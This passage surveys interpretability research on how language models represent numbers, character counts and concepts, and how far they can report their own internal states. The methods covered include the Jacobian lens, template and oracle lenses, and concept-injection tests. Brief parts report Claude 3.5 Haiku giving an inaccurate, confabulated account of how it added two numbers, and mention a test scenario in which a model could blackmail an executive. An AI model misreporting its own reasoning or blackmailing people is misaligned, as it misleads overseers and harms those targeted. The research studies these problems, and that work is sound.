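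The formula fits other tasks less well. The nine-number summary did better than the helix on whole-number division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the activations probably contain structure that the formula misses. Researchers disagree about how models add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence that models add digit by digit, with separate circuits for each position, and calls a unified account an open problem. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found the repeating patterns in language models with different architectures, but a probe could read off a number's remainder in only some of the models that had them.

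### Counting characters to the end of a line

The most complete account of a curve in a production model concerns line breaks. Emails, source code and old court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model of such text has to predict where each line ends. People can see when a line is full, but a model receives only a sequence of token numbers. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. In one test text with lines of up to 50 characters, the last line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", would not fit, so the right prediction was a line break. In a matching text, the next word was "tin", which did fit.

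In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts. They averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, almost all of it within six dimensions. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts apart, and a separate direction for each count would use too many dimensions. A linear probe could still predict the count almost perfectly, so a probe's success does not show what shape the representation has.

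The curve also makes it easier to compare the character count with the line width, which the model stores on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, the components that let one position in the text draw on earlier ones, rotate one curve against the other so that a count matches a width slightly larger than itself. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break only when the current line is nearly full. One head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. In later layers, it represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary then separates the words that fit from those that don't.

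Two experiments showed that the model uses the curve. When the researchers removed the six dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and changed little elsewhere. They also replaced the part of the activation in those dimensions with the average for a different count, leaving the text the same. This could change whether the model broke the line.

The ordinary phrase "about 42 characters into the line" predicts most of this state. The geometry predicts some things the phrase doesn't, such as a probe for one count also responding faintly to certain counts well above and below it. The state therefore falls between the first two grades, because everyday language can express its value but describing its form requires mathematics.

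### Why an SAE breaks a curve into pieces

A researcher who looks at the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) one at a time might never think to describe the circle they represent together. An SAE can reconstruct a whole circle from a few latents, but most points then need two latents at once. With more latents, each one can point almost directly at one part of the circle, which lowers the sparsity penalty. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a toy circle. Each latent took over one arc, and this division slightly lowered the loss.

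Ten latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku cover the number of characters since the last line break. One is active from roughly 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. The texts that activate either one can be about anything, so someone would have to count characters to see what they share. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that most of their sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B had latents that were active on years with the same last digit, while other latents followed the decade. If the examples for one of the last-digit latents included 1914, 1944 and 1964, a description might wrongly mention war. Bhalla and colleagues warn that inspecting such latents one at a time can yield no meaning or a spurious one.

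Some latents that look arbitrary alone belong to a group that is easy to describe. To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that tend to be active together or tend to exclude one another. They recovered known structures for temperature and colour, and found a previously unidentified structure for how uncertain a measurement is in scientific text. They could describe this new structure in a phrase once they saw the whole group.

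Counting undescribed latents one by one can therefore exaggerate how much of a model is beyond description. But grouping latents does not always lead to an explanation. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how hard they were to split into simpler features. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, not necessarily in that order, so eight other groups scored higher than all three. They could not tell whether they had failed to interpret some of the high-scoring groups or whether GPT-2 has few features of this kind.

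### A sum the model explained wrongly

None of these experiments asked a model to explain itself. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did ask, after tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces parts of a model with a more interpretable approximation and follows which features activate which others on a particular prompt. They found two paths that run in parallel:

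```
approximate path:   about 36 + about 60             →  the sum is near 92
exact path:         ends in 6 + ends in 9           →  the sum ends in 5
combined:           near 92 and ends in 5           →  95
```

The model needs both paths to reach 95, because the approximate one leaves several candidates and the exact one gives only the last digit, 5. The "ends in 6 + ends in 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it in texts that are not about arithmetic. In one text, it helped to predict the year of a journal article from the volume number, 36, and the year before the journal began, 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

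The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The circuit behind the one-word answer contained the same features as before. The model did combine the 6 with the 9, but nothing in the circuit corresponds to the carried 1 or the sum of the tens. A *confabulation* is a fluent statement about an internal state that is either false or not caused by that state.

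A lack of words can't explain the mistake, because the model could easily have written, in plain English, "I estimated that the sum was near 92 and separately worked out that it ends in 5."

The Anthropic researchers attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation and its actual method to imitation. The model learned to explain sums from human-written explanations in its training data, which describe the method taught in school. It learned to add through a different process, in which training strengthened whatever produced right answers, whether or not it matched those explanations.

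The model may also have given the standard explanation partly because it lacked access to the states on the two paths. If those states could not influence its later explanation, it could rely only on what people usually say. But it might equally have had access and still given the standard answer, because that is the most likely text after such a question. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could try to distinguish them by changing one of the paths, for example by swapping in a different approximate sum, and then asking the model how it got its answer. If the explanation never reflected the change, that would suggest the model lacks access. If it did, they would still have to rule out that the model had invented a new explanation to fit a new answer.

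### Whether mathematical words would be enough

One could object that these states do have words, because mathematics is a language too. Models can use a great deal of it, so a capable model with access to its own circles and curves could describe them as well as researchers do.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) reports that models can state with some accuracy how much weight they give to different attributes when making a decision, and that training improves this ability. These weights are numbers the models learned, so an answer about an internal process can be quantitative. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain its own features did so better than other models trained to explain them, including more capable ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the idea that models have this advantage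 the privileged access hypothesis.

Other evidence points against introspection. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so neither had an advantage in predicting itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can be better than other models at explaining their own activations, but attributes this to their architecture. A model already computes in the space its activations belong to, while a different model first has to learn how that space corresponds to its own. On that view, the advantage is not evidence of introspection, though it could still be useful to an evaluator who only wants an accurate description.

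Every structure here has a short mathematical description that a model capable of trigonometry could write, but access to a state need not include access to its shape. The activation for Friday at any one moment is a single point, not a circle. Engels and colleagues found the circle by comparing activations for all seven days, and Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues needed averages for 150 character counts to find the curve. The later layers of a model can use the point without representing the other points or their arrangement. A model could therefore have full access to "Friday" or "about 42 characters" and still be unable to say that the days form a ring or that the counts lie on a curve. To report the shape, it would need to have learned something about its own representations as a set, and ordinary training does little to encourage that.

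A correct mathematical answer would not settle the matter either, because a model that describes its weekdays as a circle may be repeating a paper from its training data, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have repeated arithmetic lessons. If Llama-3.1-8B added that it works out dates by turning the circle, it would be repeating a theory that is plausible but wrong about how it works. Researchers would learn more by asking about a value they can change, such as the number of characters in the current line. They could alter the model's internal count without changing the text, then check whether the number it reports changes by the same amount.

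## Measuring how much of a model's state it can report

Gurnee and colleagues changed a character count inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the number the model reported changed too. To do this, they first had to find the part of an activation that the report depends on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a tool for finding it, the *Jacobian lens* (J-lens). For every token in the vocabulary, the lens gives a direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to produce that token. Researchers can use these directions to estimate how much of its own state a model can report.

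### How the Jacobian lens works

The lens measures how a small change to an activation affects the model's words, on average over many texts.

1. Take the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and change it very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at the same position and at later ones. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the change, so a matrix of slopes can record it. This matrix is called a Jacobian.
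2. Average the Jacobians over many positions and texts. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, similar to those the model learned from.
3. Multiply the average by the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns a final-layer vector into a score for each token. The product has one row per token, and each row is a direction at layer ℓ, called a J-lens vector.
4. To read an activation, score it against all the J-lens vectors and list the tokens with the highest scores.

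```
average Jacobian:   J_ℓ = average of  ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)   over texts, t and t′ ≥ t
J-lens vectors:     the rows of  W_U J_ℓ
readout of h:       softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h) )
```

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

For example, given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model answered 6.

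The averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects that depend on the text. In an invented example, a small push along one direction raises the score of "basketball" by 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in three texts, while an equal push along another direction changes it by 3, −3 and 0. The effects average 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second, so the lens picks out only the first, although the second has larger effects in two of the texts. The lens can therefore miss a state that influences the model's words differently in different contexts. Relatedly, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent" directions, roughly those along which small changes grow consistently as they pass through the model.

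Including later positions matters because a model often retrieves information before it needs it. In an invited review, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", several words before it can use it. A lens that considered only the next token would tend to miss this. But the J-lens may not look very far ahead. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) breaks the lens's average over future outputs down into predictions of a few concepts over a short horizon, so the lens may be worse at finding states that a model would mention only much later.

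The lens also works only in some layers. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5 the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they show the token the model is about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could report or whether they contain something reportable that the lens fails to read.

### Separating the J-space from the rest

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can rebuild almost any activation. Without a restriction, the whole activation would count as reportable. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit each combination to a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The *J-space* is the set of points these combinations can reach. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in that set, and the remainder is the rest of the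 activation.

The toy network's three directions, A, B and C, show why the limit on how many directions can be combined matters. Combinations of two directions can reach every point in the plane, but single directions can reach only the three spokes. With a limit of one, the activation (0.8, 0.3) splits into a J-space part, (0.8, 0), which lies on spoke A, and a remainder, (0, 0.3). In a real model, the researchers approximate this split with an algorithm that adds one vector at a time. They call the choice of limit somewhat arbitrary, and a higher limit would assign more of each activation to the J-space.

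### Which part of a concept the model reports

If the J-space is where reports come from, changing the J-space part of a concept's representation should change what the model reports, and changing the remainder should not. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues derived concept vectors without using the J-lens. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting vector into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

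Next, they told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Before it answered, they replaced the activation's component along the chosen item's vector with an equally large component along another item's vector. In one trial with J-lens vectors, this changed the answer from "Soccer" to "Rugby". They repeated the swap with each part of the concept vectors, using changes of the same size, and counted how often the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers.

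| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |
| Remainder, with the concept kept out of the J-space | 0% |

For the last row, they held the relevant J-space values at their original level in every layer and at every position. This stopped later layers from using the remainder to write the concept back into the J-space. The effect disappeared, so even the 5% had probably come through the J-space.

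A share of 6.5% of the variance makes the J-space part sound smaller than it is. Variance depends on squared length, and the two parts are at right angles, so their squares add up to the square of the whole:

```
J-space part:   √0.065 ≈ 0.25 of the vector's length
remainder:      √0.935 ≈ 0.97 of the vector's length
```

The J-space part is therefore about a quarter as long as the whole vector. To make the two swaps equal in size, the researchers enlarged the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison shows that the J-space part has far more effect per unit of length, but it does not measure how much that part contributes at its natural length.

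The J-space also has an advantage partly because the researchers chose the J-lens vectors for their effect on the model's words. But this didn't guarantee that the remainder, which holds about 93% of the variance, would have almost no effect of its own. A second test used concepts that the model needs for its answer but doesn't report, like the spider in the earlier example. On 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part of the concept changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the concept out of the J-space.

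They also found attention heads that carry J-space content from one position in the text to another. When they switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that do this best, the model's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

Evidence from other models is more mixed. Nanda built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, and found that swapping J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on its reports. Experiments on poetry and arithmetic did not replicate, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is less capable. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and used closely related pairs, such as France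 and Paris. The exact percentages for Claude may therefore not carry over to other models.

### How much the J-space holds

To estimate the capacity of the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed an activation from J-lens vectors, adding more until another one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically took about 25 vectors. Those vectors never explained more than 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

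But the 25 active directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because some of them are for related words. After the model read only the word "shark", its J-space contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". When it read long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list were present after the model had read only the first few.

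Invited commentators disagreed about whether 25 is too high or too low. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who study conscious access, suggest that it may be too high (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They note that several tokens often describe one object or scene, and that most estimates of human working memory are only three or four items. In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues suggest that the capacity could be higher than the lens indicates, because the lens cannot count concepts that have no token. Both groups could be right, since the lens may count some concepts several times and miss others.

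The 10% is also not the share of concepts that the model can report. Suppose an activation contains one reportable feature of strength 1 and one unreportable feature of strength 3, at right angles. The reportable feature accounts for 1/(1 + 9) = 10% of the squared length, although it is half of the features. With nine unreportable features of strength 1 instead, the reportable one still accounts for 10% but is a tenth of the features. The 6–7% is even further from a count, because it measures how the model represents a single concept. The other 93% of the vector for "lightning" need not contain any other concept.

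Anthropic's popular summary of the results, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes the J-space as holding a few dozen concepts and less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The experiments did not measure how much of what the model represents it can report, so the figure does not show that the model can't report the other nine tenths.

A small share of the variance can still have a large effect on some tasks. Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step almost to zero, but changed the model's predictions for ordinary text much less.

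### What lies outside

Sparse autoencoders make it possible to count latents instead of measuring variance. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues scored each latent's direction against the vocabulary and measured how concentrated the scores were on a few tokens. They excluded motor features, their term for latents that mainly push the model to produce a particular next token. The remaining latents that aligned with the J-space made up a larger share of the full dictionary in the middle layers, peaking at about 15%. The rest of the dictionary consisted of motor features and latents outside the J-space.

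One latent aligned with the J-space responds to numerical limits, and its strongest examples include phrases such as "strictly positive". Its top tokens are "limit" in several forms and languages, although the model is usually not about to write that word. The least aligned latents mostly track syntax and bookkeeping. One represents the loop variable in code that counts down, another the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and a third the section headers of academic papers. These three latents' top tokens are unrelated to what the latents appear to represent.

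Each example of the features that Gurnee and colleagues describe as encoding "no nameable concept" has a label that people can understand. One is "the first digit of a page range", which is longer than a token but still a good name. Because a phrase can name these features, they are not evidence of alien concepts.

Some latents outside the J-space may have no route into the model's reports, while others may only lack a one-token name. For example, no single token means "first digit of a page range", so a latent for it could score poorly on a token-based test even if the model could easily describe it. The share also depends on the dictionary, as other counts of latents do.

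### Using a property without its label

The contents of the J-space also depend on the question the model is asked. In the earlier example, "adjective" was absent when Sonnet 4.5 was predicting an adjective but appeared when the model had to name the part of speech. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by putting one of two questions before the same passage and reading the lens at every token of the passage. Because only the question differed, any difference in the readouts must have come from the question.

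When the model read a passage set in the past, the label "past" never appeared in the J-space while it was predicting the next word, but did appear when it was asked when the events took place. The same pattern held for British and American spelling, formality, tone and grammatical number. In each case the model's predictions were consistent with the property. For example, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the label for the dialect was largely missing from the J-space.

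Character counts gave an even clearer result. The researchers set the model three tasks on passages with lines of limited width. In each task, they also tried replacing every J-lens vector for a number in the forties with the vector for the matching number in the sixties.

| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text and break the line in the right place | Almost none | The line breaks in the same place |
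| State how many characters the line has | Present at 20 positions in one passage | The answer changes from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Present at even more positions | The answer changes from F to S |

The model used the count in all three tasks, but the count entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or work with it. This happened even when the model was asked to count the characters in each line without writing anything down. After a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

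The part of speech and the character count both have names, so an evaluator who doesn't ask about a state learns little when the model's report omits it.

The replacement also changed the number that the model reported without changing where it broke the line, which shows that a report can differ from the state that guides behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the curve of character counts to decide where to break lines, and Sonnet 4.5 may do something similar. If so, Sonnet 4.5 represents the count in two forms, one for breaking lines and one for reporting, and changing the second need not change the first. To find out whether the report changes with the count that guides line breaks, researchers would have to change the curve and then ask the model for the number.

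Gurnee and colleagues separated two such forms. They showed the model a snippet of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-space, but a probe for Python code outside the J-space barely moved, although it did move for real Python code. A real past-tense sentence had the opposite effect, moving the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the list of J-lens tokens. An evaluator's wording can thus put a concept into the J-space without changing how the model represents the material.

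In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a similar division using probes, which do not depend on the vocabulary. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 lists of eight fictional characters, each described in a way that implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. While the model processed one character's description, its activations represented that character's trait and the previous character's trait in separate "slots". The directions for the same trait in the two slots were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11).

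The model used the previous-character slot to help work out who came after whom and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. But it used only the current-character slot to answer explicit questions such as "Is anyone in the story tall?", although a probe could read the answer from either slot. The model could still answer by looking back to the tokens that described the right character, so its replies would not reveal the copy in the previous-character slot.

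This limit may differ between models. Sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food" tend to make a model store two facts at one token. Several large models, including Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o, struggled with questions about such sentences, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. The latter two models may have learned a better way to use information stored like this, so evaluators should not assume that a state one model can't use in its answers is just as inaccessible to another.

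All of these experiments began with properties that the researchers could name. They could ask about the part of speech, for example, because they had a term for it. No one can write the matching question for a state that nobody can name. Paired questions can therefore show that a silent state is nameable, but not that it is unnameable.

### Concepts that take more than one token

The J-lens can identify only concepts that a single token can express. It shows "prompt injection" as two entries, "prompt" and "injection", and readers have to recognise that the two belong together. More abstract concepts may be spread over many tokens. Nanda thinks it highly unlikely that tokens and concepts match one to one, since many models split a number like 22 into two digits but probably represent it as one quantity. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues add that a vocabulary may contain "dog", "Dog" and "DOG"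 but no token for a sheepdog, or for a dog as the agent of an action rather than its object.

Failed swaps in the J-space are hard to interpret. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced one country with another in the J-space, the model's answer about the country changed as expected in 42 of 48 cases. The same method failed in all 48 cases with small numbers. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't line up with the tokens for those numbers.

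The language of the vocabulary also affects what the lens can name. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as 是什么意思 ("what does it mean?"). Nanda and colleagues found four such tokens in the J-lens readouts for ambiguous sentences, including crossword clues, wordplay and lines of poetry that at first look like prose. When they pushed the model away from the directions for these tokens, it became less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. But removing the directions had little effect, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

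Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar states, which single-token directions can't reveal. If so, the same state could have a one-token name in one model and appear nameless in another. The missing name would reflect a gap in the second model's vocabulary and wouldn't be evidence of an alien concept.

Combining the J-lens vectors for several tokens doesn't solve the problem, because a sum or average gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains. Gurnee and colleagues developed two alternatives. One is the *template lens*, which starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes passages that would naturally continue with it, and the researchers average the model's activations at the point where the word would come. They then adjust the result for how activations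 vary in general.

The template lens worked about equally well on questions whose unspoken concept was one, two, three or four tokens long, while the J-lens did much worse as the concepts got longer. For photosynthesis, the J-lens showed only "phot". Replacing the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early instead of the intermediate step. It also needs a few hundred runs of the model for each word, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

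The *oracle lens* works without a fixed list. One model proposes short phrases for an activation, and a second model turns each phrase into a direction. Training rewards the first model when a combination of those directions rebuilds the activation well. In a test where the model under study could blackmail an executive, the J-lens showed blackmail only as the fragment "black", while the oracle lens produced phrases such as "expose his affair and". On average, the oracle lens's phrases explained 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's activations. That figure was measured after a rescaling, so it can't be compared directly with the J-lens's 10%.

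These tools might also help explain positions where the top J-lens tokens make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues have not studied these positions systematically, and they can't tell whether the cause is noise from the averaging, a concept without a one-token name, or content they fail to recognise. If a phrase from the oracle lens let people predict when the same pattern would appear in new texts, that would suggest the concept only needed a longer name. If no phrase did, researchers would still have to rule out an artefact before treating the pattern as a possible alien concept.

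## Placing a known state in a model and asking it to name it

A lens shows which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, but researchers seldom know for certain what a naturally occurring activation represents. In *concept injection*, researchers add a known concept's vector to the model's activations, so they know what a correct report would be.

1. They build the concept's vector, usually from the same kind of "Tell me about" prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used.
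2. They choose a layer and a strength α, and replace each activation h there with h + αv, where v is the vector.
3. They tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into it, then ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. They score noticing and naming separately. They also ask the question without injecting anything, because a model that always claimed to notice a thought would otherwise look perfect.

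Researchers have to choose the injection strength carefully. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey found that models usually failed to detect weak injections, while very strong ones dominated the reply. For example, a strong injection of "dust" made Claude Opus 4.1 claim that there was a faint speck of dust.

### Four criteria for an introspective report

A correct answer can have several causes, so Lindsey set four conditions for calling a report introspective.

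- *Accuracy*: the description of the state is true.
- *Grounding*: the description depends on the state and would change if the state did. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
- *Internality*: the influence runs inside the network. A model that works out that someone has tampered with it by reading its own odd replies does not meet this condition.
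- *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents the fact that it is in the state before it reports it. Suppose an injection makes the word "love" more likely. A model that starts a sentence with "I am thinking about" may then finish it with "love" without having registered anything about itself.

The last condition is why the experimenters first ask whether the model detects a thought. An urge to write "love" does not by itself make the model answer "yes". Lindsey regarded this as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation but did not claim to have found one.

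Researchers can test the criteria of grounding and internality on any state they can change, even one that has no name. But to score the accuracy of a description, they have to know what the state represents.

### What the Claude models reported

Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 words. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, where success meant reporting an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then naming it correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one.

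To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer is no. The number of yeses did not rise. The model could also have claimed to detect a thought as an excuse to discuss the concept, so another prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

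In another experiment, which didn't require the model to name a state, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply had no such effect. The model's answer about its intention therefore depended on an earlier internal state, even though the reason was made up.

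### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, Qwen noticed up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but correctly named at most 13.9%. At its best layer, Llama noticed 31.7% and correctly named 12.9%. Neither model reported an injected thought in the trials without an injection.

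The wrong names were mostly unrelated to the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Qwen's other wrong answers also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened, but not what it is. On their account, a model gives the right name because the injected vector keeps pushing it towards that word while it writes.

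The wrong answers alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The model that graded the replies had instructions to be extremely lenient, so it may have counted near misses as correct, which would leave mostly unrelated words among the errors. Three further experiments do not depend on how the wrong answers relate to the concept.

| What Lederman and Mahowald changed or measured | Noticing | Naming |
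|---|---|---|
| They put the concept's word into the dialogue before the question | Rose by at most 11.4 points in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama | Rose by up to 17.7 points in Qwen and 9.3 in Llama |
| They stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply | Changed little | Fell sharply for injections at later layers |
| They recorded when Qwen's answer appeared | Often clear from the first token | Wrong names came after about 12 words, correct ones after about 15 to 43 |

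If one process produced both the "yes" and the name, these changes should have affected both about equally. But when the injection was at an early layer, stopping it early did not significantly affect naming, so some information about the concept can remain after the injection stops.

Some of the apparent noticing is a tendency to say yes to this kind of prompt. In 29% of coherent replies at one layer and strength, Qwen said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it said yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At other layers, it claimed to notice its own injected thoughts more often than it said yes to any of these other questions, and Lederman and Mahowald base their argument on those layers.

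### Two mechanisms inside the network

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found a similar split inside Gemma 3 27B. Macar and colleagues traced the model's ability to detect a disturbance to two groups of features. One group, which they call gates, promotes the answer "no" by default. The other group, the evidence carriers, contains hundreds of thousands of features that each respond to disturbances in particular directions. When enough evidence carriers are active, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes".

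Some evidence carriers are specific to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and changes of topic. Different concepts activate different carriers, but they feed into the same gates. This could explain how a model can detect a disturbance without reporting its subject, because the gates contribute something closer to a yes or no than to a subject.

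Naming the injected thought depends much less on the gates than noticing it does. When the researchers switched off the features' response to the injection, noticing fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they also supplied the claim of detection, so that the model only had to name the thought, naming fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. Noticing worked best when the injection was at a middle layer, while naming improved as the injection moved towards the later layers.

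Training strongly affects whether a model can tell if a thought has been injected. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce it.

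Macar and colleagues then used injections of 400 concepts to train a single vector that is added permanently to one layer of Gemma. On 100 concepts not used in training, the model noticed injections 74.7 percentage points more often, with no false alarms, and both noticed and named the concept 54.7 points more often. When the researchers supplied the claim of detection, naming rose by only 21.9 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from making the model more likely to report what it already detects. Without this training, a model can fail to report much of what it could report with it, though every concept in the training and the test had a word.

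### The dispute over whether this is introspection

In the standard test, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel separated the two with a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but nobody changes its activations. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often called these trials injections. With a third choice, that the text had been manipulated, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen3-32B mostly said nothing had happened.

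Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting anomalies. They add that even a perfect score would not prove introspection in the strong sense. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length, and it would often be right without representing its own states.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an internal anomaly can be introspective if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. They listed ten words in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model for the position. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no earlier output of its own to draw on. Three small open models were right between 44% and 66% of the time, averaged over several ways of labelling the positions, compared with 10% for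 guessing among the ten positions.

The researchers found one group of attention heads that affects whether the model reports a position and another, of one or two heads, that affects which position it reports. When they combined the first group's outputs from an injection at one word with the second group's outputs from an injection at another, the model named the second group's position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's in 3% to 5%. When they reset the first group to its normal outputs, the model mostly stopped reporting positions, even when the second group still carried the location. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does not translate the disturbance directly into an answer. But an alarm with a separate on-off switch would behave the same way, so the result does not answer the objection about the simple program.

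They also changed the text instead of the activations, replacing one of the ten words with the concept's name. The models identified its position at most about 11% of the time. This is a milder test than the gaslight prompt, since one more unrelated word hardly stands out in a list of unrelated words.

Much of the disagreement is about how strictly to define "introspection". Someone who questions a model usually wants to know whether a state is present, whatever its cause, so it matters less to them if the model confuses a prompt with an injection. A bigger problem for them is a model that detects only unusual states, because it might use a nameless state routinely and so fail to detect it.

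### When the word exists and the model does not produce it

All 500 concepts that Macar and colleagues tested have everyday names, yet Gemma's detection rate ranged from 100% to 0%. It detected 55 of the concepts in at least 90% of trials and 63 in none of 100 trials. "Garlic" and "chocolate" were among the easiest, but it never detected "silk", "pillows" or "irony".

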